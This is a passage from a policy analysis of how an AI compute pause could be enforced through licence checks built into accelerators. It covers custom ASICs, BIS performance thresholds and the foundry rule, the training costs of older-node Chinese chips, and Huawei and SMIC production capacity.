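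The three memory makers and the main packagers could test whether a stack count works by giving an auditor their 2026 shipping records in confidence. If the auditor could account for all but 1 or 2 per cent of the stacks, governments could rely on the count to estimate how deep a pause would be. If a tenth remained unexplained, the count would be useless for that purpose, because a 90 per cent cut can leave only a tenth running. Laboratories could also take apart Huawei's newest HBM accelerators to see who made the memory, as they did with the 910C. They found Samsung and SK hynix memory in that chip. If the new ones contain mostly CXMT stacks, and CXMT's yield approaches 70 per cent before licence-enforcing chips are ready, foreign memory makers will have little power over Chinese designs.

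## Custom chips and new chip designers

Nvidia is on course to use about half of the world's HBM in 2026. Much of the rest goes into custom application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), accelerators that cloud and AI companies design for their own use. A rule that named only Nvidia would not cover them. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because of the TPUs it designs itself.

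### How much of the market Nvidia does not supply

Estimates of the custom share depend on whether analysts count servers or chips. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts servers built around custom ASICs at 27.8 per cent of AI servers in 2026. Estimates by chip are higher. JPMorgan expects custom ASICs to make up 41 per cent of accelerators shipped in 2026 and 54 per cent in 2027, according to 李's *摩根大通：定制芯片2027年出货占比将超GPU，博通TPU“供应链隐身”不代表订单存疑* (2026). The growth rates in DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) imply that custom chips make up about 7.2 million of 2026's 15.8 million high-end accelerators, or 46 per cent.

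The depth of a pause depends on compute, and most custom chips are less powerful than Nvidia's. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, Nvidia shipped 65.5 per cent of new AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, and Google and Amazon together shipped about 27 per cent. The total was equivalent to about 4.5 million H100s. At the growth rate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, it would have reached 9 million by the third quarter of 2026. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in that quarter, equivalent to 2 million H100s, would be 22 per cent of that total. If Amazon kept its earlier share, Google and Amazon would still have about 27 per cent together.

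A different method gives a slightly higher figure. Nvidia's 2026 accelerators average about 3.9 times the computing power of an H100, and Broadcom's recent TPUs about 2.5 times. If every custom chip matched the TPUs and every other chip matched Nvidia's, custom chips would provide 31 to 35 per cent of new compute, based on the chip counts above. About 30 per cent is therefore a reasonable estimate for 2026. DIGITIMES expects shipments of custom chips to more than double next year while Nvidia's grow by 18 per cent, so the share will probably rise.

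If a mandate had bound only Nvidia at the end of 2025, the outside share would have been 34.5 per cent, and the deepest possible cut would have settled at about 65 per cent. Adding Google, Amazon and AMD would have brought most of the outside share under the mandate, since the four companies shipped 97 per cent of the compute that Voronoi counted. Huawei shipped the other 3 per cent. A mandate on these four American companies would thus cover nearly all of today's accelerators outside China.

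A rule that named companies would soon need updating. OpenAI plans to deploy its own chip, developed with Broadcom, by the end of this year, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Voronoi's figures omit Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA, though Epoch AI notes that both companies make far fewer chips than Google or Amazon. Start-ups such as Cerebras also design AI chips. Dilmegani's *Top 30+ AI Chip Makers* lists more than 30 companies, although some of them make phone chips or are foundries. Until the rule was updated to include a new company, that company could sell chips without a licence check, and those chips would stay unlicensed.

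### Google and Amazon as owners of their own chips

Google used to keep its TPUs in its own data centres and rent them out through its cloud, but it now sells them as well. Parekh reports that Anthropic has signed five-year leases worth $161.2 billion for TPU systems supplied through Broadcom, and that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs. In 2027, Oracle will become the first large cloud company other than Google to rent TPUs to its customers. Amazon rents out its Trainium chips, while Microsoft and Meta use their custom chips mainly for their own services.

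Sales to outsiders make TPUs easier to regulate, because each sale involves a buyer, a contract and sometimes an export. US export law barely applies to a TPU that Google installs in Iowa, but a domestic law on chip sales could cover Google's purchase of the TPU from Broadcom. It is less clear that such a law would cover Trainium, because an Amazon subsidiary designs the chip and Amazon's data centres use it. A law would need to cover making, importing or operating a chip as well as selling it.

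A licence check in firmware is also weaker when a company runs its own chips. Nvidia signs the firmware for chips that other companies run, so a customer who wanted to remove the check would have to defeat Nvidia's security. Google controls the design of its TPUs and runs most of them, so if it wanted to ignore a pause, it might only have to sign firmware without the check. Custom chips therefore need either someone other than the designer to confirm that the check is present, or a check built into circuits that new firmware cannot bypass.

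### Choosing a threshold

BIS's measure, total processing performance (speed multiplied by bit length), applies to any accelerator, whoever makes it. Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, so it scores 13,500 × 4, or 54,000. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI. The H100 performs about 1,980 trillion of these operations a second, so the TPU performs about 4,550 trillion and scores about 4,550 × 8, or 36,400.

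Both are far above BIS's main threshold of 4,800. BIS uses whichever number format gives the highest score, which is why the B300 scores so much higher. On 8-bit numbers the B300 would score about 36,000, nearly the same as the TPU. Introl's *The Custom Silicon Inflection Point* reports that Nvidia's next accelerator, Rubin, reaches 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which would give it a score of 200,000. Its official score may be lower, because BIS doesn't count speed gained by skipping zeros.

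A designer could try to get under the threshold by dividing a product into smaller chips. BIS anticipated this with a second test, which covers chips that score at least 1,600 and have a performance density of at least 5.92. Density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Cutting a chip into equal pieces reduces its score and area by the same proportion, so the density stays the same. An H100 has a density of about 19, and so would each quarter of it. The quarters would score below the main threshold, but the second test would still cover them, so the designer would have to keep cutting until each piece scored less than 1,600.

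| Chip | Score | Pieces needed to get below 4,800 | Pieces needed to get below 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 4 | 10 |
| Google TPU v7 | 36,400 | 8 | 23 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 12 | 34 |

Replacing one B300 with 34 separate chips would be impractical for most buyers, because the chips would spend much of their time exchanging data over slower links. But a customer could order dies that score 1,500 each, which is below both thresholds, and pay a packager to join eleven of them into a module slightly more powerful than an H100. A threshold therefore has to apply to the finished module, which the foundry may never see.

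Counting whole clusters would make splitting pointless, since the small chips add up to the same total. As Ansari describes, a 2023 US executive order required cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. That is about 50,000 H100s at 8 bits. The order was in force until January 2025. BIS's November rule and the MIRI draft treaty also count whole clusters, with much lower limits. However, the licence check has to be built into a chip before anybody knows which cluster it will join. A cluster limit could decide whose chips need licences to run, but every chip would need the licence-checking circuits.

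A low threshold would also cover some consumer hardware, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, which scores about 5,300. Since Buterin wants to exempt consumer devices, he would need either a higher threshold or a separate test for chips intended for data centres. A higher threshold would be simpler, but it would let designers sell slower accelerators without the check.

### The foundry rule of January 2025

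The closest precedent for a rule on new designers followed the discovery of a TSMC processor in a Huawei accelerator. Press reports traced the order to Sophgo, another Chinese designer, which denied any dealings with Huawei. At the time, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this guidance was not enough. Some chips exceed the performance threshold with fewer transistors, and customers could lie about a chip's performance or have another company combine several dies. Contracts could bar the foundry from opening the design files, and even with the files, the foundry would struggle to work out the chip's performance.

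BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or packager exports a logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below, BIS presumes that it is a controlled accelerator. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes how to rebut this presumption. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) explains that a trusted designer can do this by giving the foundry a datasheet or similar statement of the chip's performance and density. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packager can package the chip and state how many transistors the finished product contains, which must normally be fewer than 30 billion.

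BIS initially approved 33 designers and 24 packagers. Smaller designers from Taiwan and a group of friendly countries could vouch for their chips provisionally if they gave the foundry information about themselves. Each quarter, the foundry had to send BIS this information with product names and quantities. Under the terms published in 2025, a designer can get provisional status after 13 April 2026 only by applying for full approval, and that status lapses 180 days after it applies. A start-up that applied on 14 April would have had until 11 October to be approved or find another way to prove its chip was below the threshold.

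Foundries had 15 days to comply. The trade press reported in February 2025 that TSMC had begun holding back chips from Chinese customers who had not moved their packaging to an approved company, which suggests that a foundry can apply such a rule quickly. BIS corrected the text of its control list that month. The rule later lost much of its geographical reach because the Trump administration dropped the AI diffusion framework's nearly worldwide export licence requirement, on which the rule had relied. The presumption probably now matters mainly for chips going to China and other destinations where exports still require a licence.

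The rule's first two years show that a government can sort the world's advanced chips by presumption without stopping production, but not how many dishonest designers got through. No public figures show how many applications BIS has refused or whether a foundry has ever caught a false datasheet.

For a mandate, governments could presume that every logic chip at these nodes needs a licence check unless a trusted party states that the chip is too slow to need one. Most phone and network chips would be exempt on that basis. But the designers BIS has approved include Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. BIS trusts them because they are unlikely to supply China secretly, but they are also the companies a pause would most need to bind. They could still vouch for a chip's speed, but an outsider would have to test the licence check. BIS excludes Chinese-owned designers partly because they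 may come under pressure to give foundries false information. An American designer could come under similar pressure if its own government wanted to keep running AI during a pause.

### Who should be responsible

The law could hold the designer, foundry, packager or cloud operator responsible for the licence check. The table compares them, leaving out companies in China.

| Party | How many | What it can see | What it could fake |
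|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Four supply most of the compute; BIS first approved 33 | The circuits, firmware and true performance | A datasheet, or firmware that skips the check |
| Foundry | TSMC, Samsung and Intel at the leading edge | The process node, circuit patterns and number of wafers | How many wafers it made, and of which design |
| Packager | Four main firms; BIS first approved 24 | The finished module, its memory and how it behaves when switched on | Transistor counts, or good modules reported as scrap |
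| Cloud operator | Five own 71% of the compute | Customers, hours of use, power and network traffic | Records of its own use |

Chip designers know the most about their chips, but new designers keep appearing, and most of them need outside help. Broadcom and Marvell have about 90 per cent of the market for custom AI chips, according to 李, with Broadcom alone at 80 to 85 per cent. According to Epoch AI, Google sets the TPU's overall architecture, while Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. If Broadcom and Marvell had to put the licence check into every accelerator they worked on, a new AI company could not avoid it just by commissioning its own chip from them. It could still avoid the check by hiring a smaller design firm, such as Taiwan's Alchip, or by building its own team.

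Cloud operators, unlike the other three, can see how people use the chips. They already record chip-hours, power and networking for billing. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from such measurements, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Customers can also divide a job among several operators, and Google would be reporting on itself when it trains its own model on its own TPUs. Operators could help carry out a pause, but they cannot add circuits to a chip they have already bought.

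The foundry is the best place to enforce the requirement. There are very few foundries, and each knows which process node it is using. BIS chose foundries to file its quarterly reports for a similar reason, because a small number of them can help check many more designers and packagers. A foundry also gains less than a designer from hiding an unlicensed chip. The foundry still needs access to the designer's files and needs the packager to test the finished module, so a workable rule would place duties on all three and let the foundry refuse the order if the designer or packager failed to cooperate.

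### One security block for every design

The foundry's job would be much easier if every accelerator contained the same security block. Chip designers routinely license ready-made blocks from other companies, and Petrie expects them to add his in the same way. The blocks would take up very little silicon. Rival designers AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have already helped create a shared security block called Caliptra, which is open source and checks a chip's firmware when it starts. It is one of the designs that Petrie and colleagues recommend as a basis for their guarantee processor.

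Petrie's blocks would be harder to standardise than Caliptra. Each one has to control something the chip needs, and the right place for it differs between a GPU, a TPU and a wafer-sized Cerebras processor. Somebody would have to audit each layout to make sure no useful part of the chip worked without the blocks. Petrie also wires the regulator's public key permanently into the circuit. This protects the key from owners, but replacing it in a design would require new masks, and chips already made could never accept the new key.

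The audit would burden small designers most because its cost would depend little on how many chips they sold. If fitting and checking the blocks cost $10 million per design, Google would pay about $3 a chip across the 3.4 million chips that DIGITIMES's figures imply for it this year, while a start-up selling 10,000 chips would pay $1,000 a chip. Governments could pay for the audits or publish approved layouts for common kinds of processor. Exempting small designers would be riskier, because if each could make up to 1 per cent of new compute without the check, ten of them could produce all the compute that can remain outside the scheme if it is to achieve a 90 per cent cut.

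Supporters of a mandate can reply that few start-ups would reach such volumes, because hardly anyone can buy enough leading-edge capacity. TSMC makes the chips of all five of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware. Introl, which sells data-centre services, puts demand for TSMC's 3 nanometre process at roughly three times the supply. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that even Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, cited shortages of parts and data-centre space when analysts found his sales forecast cautious in September. OpenAI's entry also supports the reply, because its new chip still comes through Broadcom.

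Scarcity is a bigger barrier to start-ups than to large companies that already have capacity. The four biggest American AI chip designers used only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced processor wafers in 2025. If a phone-chip company moved wafers equal to 1.3 per cent of the world total into accelerators, and got as much compute from each wafer, it would supply a tenth of new AI compute. It would still need HBM or a design that didn't need it. But TSMC would see the new design before making it, so the reply is convincing as long as foundries refuse designs without the block. It is a much weaker argument for applying the mandate only to today's designers.

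To find out how many designers account for a significant share of AI compute, BIS could ask TSMC, Samsung and Intel for every design above the threshold in 2026, with its owner and the number of wafers, and publish the totals without names. If ten designers accounted for more than 99 per cent of the compute, governments could pay for every audit, and the cost to small companies would hardly matter. If dozens of other designers together accounted for 5 or 10 per cent, the standard block would have to be cheap enough for all of them.

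A government could run an engineering trial of the block by paying two small companies with very different processors to add it to their next designs, then recording the delay, the expense and any loss of speed. It should also give auditors some layouts in which a few useful circuits secretly bypass the blocks. If the auditors missed these circuits, foundries could not rely on a layout audit to enforce the mandate, even if there were few designers.

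## What it costs to train AI on older chip technology

If every leading-edge foundry refused to make accelerators that lack a licence check, a developer outside the regime could still train on chips made on an older process node. SMIC is the most likely supplier. Its newest known process is an improved version of its 7 nm technology and packs transistors much less tightly than commercial 5 nm processes, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*. The developer would need more chips, more electricity and usually more time than a rival using TSMC's newest node. A large company or a government could afford the electricity but would find it much harder to get enough chips.

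### What a newer node gives

A newer node has smaller transistors, so more of them fit on the same area of silicon and each uses less energy when it switches. TSMC says its 7 nm process has three times the logic density of its 16 nm process, and that 3 nm has about 1.6 times the density of 5 nm. Designers can use the improvement to make a chip faster or to cut its power use. The table gives TSMC's figures for both choices. The 5 nm figures come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Reveals 2nm Node*.

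| Change of node | Extra speed at the same power | Power saved at the same speed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nm to 7 nm | up to 30% | 55% |
| 7 nm to 5 nm | 15% | 30% |
| 5 nm to 3 nm | 20% | over 30% |
| 3 nm to 2 nm | 18% | 36% |
| 2 nm to A16 | 8–10% | 15–20% |

Two successive 30 per cent power savings leave 49 per cent of the original power use (0.7 × 0.7), so a 7 nm chip uses about twice as much energy per operation as an equally well designed 3 nm chip.

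The gap between real chips is often wider, because designers improve other things at the same time. Nvidia's newest accelerator, Rubin, is a 3 nm chip, while the B300 uses an improved 5 nm process. Rubin does about 1.4 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the B300, which is roughly what the change of node should give. It does three times as many 8-bit operations per joule, so design contributed another factor of two. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports a 5.6-fold rise in peak performance per watt between the TPUs of 2023 and 2025. That figure counts 8-bit operations for the newer chip, which does them twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the gain on 16-bit numbers is 2.8-fold.

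A designer limited to an old node can still adopt shorter number formats. Huawei's Ascend 950 series, for example, supports 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the earlier 910C does not. Better memory also helps without a newer processor node, especially when a chip is running a finished model. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that a B300 generates text only about three times as fast as Huawei's 950DT and uses about the same energy per token. Training depends more on arithmetic, so an older node is a bigger disadvantage for training than for running a finished model.

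### The cost of one large run

Two formulas give the cost of a training run:

chip-hours = training operations ÷ (operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × (hardware cost per hour + power × electricity price)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for utilisation above 40 per cent during training.

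A training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations at 40 per cent utilisation would need about 694 million chip-hours and 694 GWh on a chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and draws 1 kW. On an older chip that performs 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and draws 0.7 kW, it would need about 1.74 billion chip-hours and 1,215 GWh. At $0.08 per kWh, the extra electricity would cost about $42 million. If the hardware for both chips costs $1 an hour, the extra chip-hours would cost just over $1 billion, about 25 times as much. With the newer chip still at $1, the older chip's hardware would have to cost about 38 cents an hour for the two runs to cost the same.

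The next table repeats the calculation for real chips, still at 40 per cent utilisation. It uses 8-bit speeds, except for the 910C.

| Chip | Peak operations per second | Power per chip | Chips needed for 100 days | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 17.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 2.5 kW | 16,500 | 99 GWh |
| Nvidia B300 | 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.9 kW | 64,000 | 300 GWh |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.92 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.6 kW | 315,000 | 1,181 GWh |
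| Huawei Ascend 910C (16-bit) | 0.78 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.4 kW | 370,000 | 1,278 GWh |

The Rubin figures come from Nvidia's specification for a 100 MW data centre with 40,000 of the chips, and the 950DT figures from Huawei's specification for a 64-chip cabinet. Rubin's power figure includes its share of the whole data centre's power, while the other power figures cover only the computing equipment, so the table slightly understates Rubin's lead.

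A rack of 72 B300s costs about $5 million, according to Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, and a Rubin rack costs up to $8.8 million, according to 3DTested's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*. If the price of each rack is spread over five years of constant use, the training run costs about $269 million on B300s and $119 million on Rubins, including electricity. For a run on 950DTs to match the B300 total, each chip and its share of the cabinet would have to cost about $10,000. To match the Rubin total, they would have to cost only $1,400, because the electricity for the run on 950DTs would alone cost $94 million.

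If each 950DT costs $20,000, the run would cost about $440 million, nearly four times the cost on Rubins but within reach of a government or a large AI company. The developer would also need $6.3 billion to buy the 315,000 chips, though it could use them for other work afterwards.

### Huawei's systems and Nvidia's

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its 2025 CloudMatrix 384 connected 384 Ascend 910Cs and reached about 300 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers, compared with about 180 × 10<sup>15</sup> for Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 NVL72. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) calculated in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Huawei's system drew 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's, or 2.5 times as much per operation. Tom's Hardware put the power per operation at 2.3 times Nvidia's in *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

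TSMC made most of the 910C's processor dies on its 7 nm process, according to Patel and colleagues, and the GB200's on its improved 5 nm process. TSMC's 30 per cent power saving would explain a factor of about 1.4. The remaining factor of roughly 1.75 came from the design of the chips and the system, including Huawei's network. CloudMatrix needed 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. Nvidia had dropped a similar design in 2022 because it was too expensive, used too much power and was too unreliable.

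The gap has since widened. Rubin performs about five times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the 950DT, and about twelve times as many 8-bit operations. The 950DT is slower than the 910C on 16-bit numbers, so developers gain from upgrading only if they train in shorter formats. Nobody outside Huawei has confirmed which node the 950 series uses, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to manufacturing.

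### Software, networking and breakdowns

Real training runs often fall well short of 40 per cent utilisation, even on Nvidia chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a figure of 21 per cent of the 16-bit peak for a run on B300s, or 18 per cent including the slow periods after restarts. Nvidia's own engineers did much better, training DeepSeek-V3 at 1,648 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second per chip, about 37 per cent of the 8-bit peak, after software changes alone made training 1.3 times as fast in three months.

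Huawei's chips have gained even more from software. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 910Cs. At first, communication between chips took up 52 per cent of the time they spent running operations. The engineers divided the work differently and rewrote the slowest pieces of code, which raised utilisation from 11.7 to 34.2 per cent. If these figures are relative to the chip's 16-bit peak, each chip's useful speed rose from about 91 to 267 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second. Nvidia's DeepSeek-V3 result is 18 times the first speed and 6 times the second. The models and number formats differ, so these ratios are rough, but software clearly reduced the gap more than a newer node would.

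Not every team could repeat this. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes an attempt to run two large models on 16 Ascend 910 cards. The team needed twelve patches to the source code, turned off several performance features to get correct answers, and had to work around recurring device faults.

A developer that uses more chips also loses more training time to breakdowns. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 GPUs, failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days (陶, 2026, *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*), or about once every 2,060 chip-days. At that rate, the 100-day run in the table would stop every three hours on Rubins, every 46 minutes on B300s and every nine minutes on 950DTs. If each failure stopped the whole cluster for five minutes, the developer would lose 3 per cent of the time on Rubins, 11 per cent on B300s and 53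 per cent on 950DTs.

Developers can avoid much of this loss by keeping most of the cluster running while they restart the failed part. When Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several groups of 8,960 TPUs, it made useful progress 93 per cent of the time, according to Jouppi and colleagues. Huawei claims to have cut daily training failures by 70 per cent but has not given the starting rate, so Cunningham assumes that an Ascend cluster makes progress between 40 and 75 per cent of the time. Using this range and a utilisation of about 30 per cent, Cunningham estimates that the B300's useful training speed is eight to ten times that of a 910C or 950DT, although its peak speed is only about five times as high.

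### Which limit binds first

The Chinese delivery company Meituan trained a large model, LongCat-2.0, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham estimates that this took about 10<sup>25</sup> operations and 33 days, probably on chips similar to Huawei's older 910B. Meituan's account is plausible, though the company has not published the duration or the failure rate. By this estimate, older chips can already reach the limit that Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest for a single training run.

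A run 100 times as large, at 10<sup>27</sup> operations, would be much harder. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs would take about 49 days to train a model like Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which needs roughly 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At that speed, the larger run would take the same chips 5.6 years. To finish it in 100 days, a developer would need about a million of them, nearly two-thirds of the 1.6 million Ascend units that Huawei planned to make in 2026, according to TrendForce. Even at the Shenzhen team's much better utilisation, the run would take about 430,000 910Cs. The final run may also use a fifth or less of a project's total compute, because developers first test designs and train smaller versions.

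Huawei says customers have installed more than 1,000 of its 910C systems, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each system has 384 chips, a thousand systems running at 34 per cent utilisation could complete 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about 113 days. But the systems belong to many customers in many places, so they would be hard to combine into one cluster, and all their other work would have to stop.

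Power is a weaker limit in China. A million 950DTs would draw about 1.6 GW, as much as a large power station produces. Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of chips but has plenty of electricity, having added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the whole US grid has. A smaller country might struggle to supply 1.6 GW, and a secret project could hardly hide that much power use. A developer can use fewer chips and less power by training for longer, but a model that takes several years to train may be out of date when it is finished.

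### How the penalty will change

The energy penalty will grow if TSMC keeps improving and SMIC does not. By TSMC's figures, a 7 nm chip uses about twice as much energy per operation as a 3 nm chip, 3.2 times as much as a 2 nm chip and nearly four times as much as one made on A16. TSMC aimed to have A16 ready for production in 2026 and expects to produce the next node, A14, in 2028. According to SemiAnalysis, SMIC can keep advancing without EUV machines by using more exposures and tighter design rules, but each step adds cost and risk. Huawei is also trying to stack layers of logic, which would fit more transistors into a package without making them smaller. It plans to roughly double performance with each of its next two chip series.

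Better algorithms lower the cost of training by reducing the number of operations a developer needs. LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token. Training it with all of them active would have taken about 33 times as much compute. That figure overstates the saving, because a model that used all its parameters would probably be more capable, but such designs clearly help developers with weak chips.

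Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability *a*-fold every year, and an outsider has *k* times less useful compute than the leading developer. The outsider can then match the leader's present model after ln *k* ÷ ln *a* years without buying more chips. If *k* is 9, this takes 3.2 years when compute needs halve every year and two years when they fall threefold. The leader normally uses the same algorithms to move further ahead, but in a soft pause its licensed chips would stop while the outsider's kept running. Buterin's pause would last one to two years, so on these assumptions an outsider with as many chips as the leader would not catch up before the pause ended, and one with fewer chips would take longer.

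These estimates rest on very few measured runs. Researchers at Hugging Face examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform and found only one notable developer, Zhipu AI, that documented training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei could provide better evidence by entering MLPerf, the standard AI training benchmarks, where Nvidia has already submitted results for DeepSeek-V3. An independent laboratory could also train the same model to the same quality on both companies' systems for several weeks, then publish the chip-hours, metered electricity and time lost to failures. If each Nvidia chip did about five times as much training work as a Huawei chip, the difference in peak speed would explain nearly all of the gap, and Huawei would need better chips to close it. If each did about ten times as much, about half the gap would come from software, networking and breakdowns, which Chinese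 engineers could reduce without a newer manufacturing process.

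## Chinese chips and factories outside the regime

Chinese companies will make roughly 3 per cent of the AI compute added worldwide in 2026. If every other maker obeyed a mandate, only this share would fall outside it, and a soft pause could cut the world's AI compute by up to 97 per cent. The share will probably not grow much before 2028, because Chinese chipmakers lack good memory and the best lithography machines. But most of this compute will be in one country, where developers could keep training large models while other countries' chips stood idle.

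### Accelerator output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators this year, up from 800,000 in 2025. It worked out how much memory Huawei could get from each source and how many chips that memory would supply. The last column of the table gives the chips' peak speed in H100 equivalents.

| Accelerator | Units | Memory | Compute in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
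| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

The 910Cs provide nearly 40 per cent of the compute, and Huawei will struggle to replace them once the stockpile runs out. The smuggling figures are speculative, as Epoch AI admits, because they come from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

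Some other estimates count processor dies instead of finished accelerators. Fedasiuk and Torres's figure of 1.6 million dies for 2026 would be enough for only 800,000 accelerators, because the 910C and the 950 each contain two.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei produces about 80 per cent of China's AI compute, which leaves the equivalent of 220,000 H100s from other Chinese designers. JPMorgan expected Cambricon, the best known of these, to get 300,000 to 350,000 large chips from SMIC in 2026, according to 3DTested. If each is about as fast as an Ascend 950, together they equal 150,000 to 175,000 H100s, which fits Epoch AI's figure.

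Nvidia's 2026 output is equivalent to about 23 million H100s. If Nvidia has kept the 65.5 per cent share it had at the end of 2025, all makers together will add about 35 million in 2026. The quarterly totals give a similar figure of 33 million, if they double every nine months from 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025. The next table uses 35 million and a growth rate of 2.6-fold a year for the world's stock of AI compute.

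| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei, in H100s | All Chinese makers | Share of new compute | Years until a 90% cut is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 1.6 million dies | 470,000 | 590,000 | 1.7% | 2.6 |
| Middle: Epoch AI's median | 880,000 | 1.1 million | 3.1% | 2.8 |
| High: top of Epoch AI's range | 1.4 million | 1.7 million | 4.9% | 3.1 |

Even under the high estimate, an effective pause comes only about half a year later than under the low one. These figures measure peak arithmetic speed. By memory bandwidth, which matters more for running trained models, Huawei's output is about 5 per cent of Nvidia's instead of 4.

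### SMIC's process, yield and capacity

SMIC's most advanced process in production is N+3. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a Huawei phone processor made on it and calculated a density of 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's 6 nm process has 108 million, and the 3 nm process behind Nvidia's Rubin has about 224 million. SMIC matches the 6 nm process only by splitting its finest wiring layer into more patterning steps. The teardown team thinks a successor process, N+4, could match TSMC's 5 nm density but would be harder to achieve than N+3 was.

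SMIC does not publish its yield or capacity for N+3, so outsiders have to estimate them. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is e<sup>−*DA*</sup>, where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the area of the die. As an illustration, Epoch AI assumes a yield of 70 per cent for a 137 mm² phone chip, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, 35 per cent of the Ascend 950's 400 mm² dies would work, but only 18 per cent of 665 mm² dies, the size used in the 910C. This is probably why Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950.

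A wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 mm². At a 35 per cent yield, this year's 1.07 million Ascend 950s would need about 43,000 wafers, or 3,600 a month, and at half that yield, 7,200 a month. Both monthly figures are modest for a large foundry, which supports Epoch AI's view that memory limits Huawei more than SMIC does. JPMorgan estimates that it takes about six months to get from starting a wafer to finishing the chip, plus two for packaging and assembly, so any extra wafers SMIC starts this month would not become accelerators until next August.

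SMIC is also losing its monopoly on advanced Chinese production. According to STEEL Team and colleagues, the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its N+3 process and the one before to Hua Hong, another foundry. A deal that traded ASML's servicing for licence checks at SMIC would therefore have to cover Hua Hong too.

### Chinese lithography

Chinese engineers finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, according to a Reuters investigation that December. Former ASML engineers helped build it, partly from components of older ASML systems, according to TrendForce's summary of the investigation. The government wants the machine to produce working chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

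By August 2026 the prototype could generate EUV light but had not exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware. The light source is one obstacle. One Chinese team turns 3.42 per cent of its laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5 per cent. Another team has produced about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 in ASML's production machines. An analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* puts China about where ASML was 15 years before its EUV machines entered mass production. China should need less time, since it knows the method works and can study ASML's machines, but it seems very unlikely to make large numbers of accelerators with EUV before 2030.

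China is closer to replacing its older DUV machines. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, has delivered its first five immersion machines, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). The factories will use them for tests before relying on them for production. Five test machines are far short of commercial scale, since ASML delivers about 130 in a typical year. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) nonetheless treats the news as an embarrassment for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that said in June that China would reach commercial scale only in the mid-2030s.

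### Did US controls slow China or push it forward?

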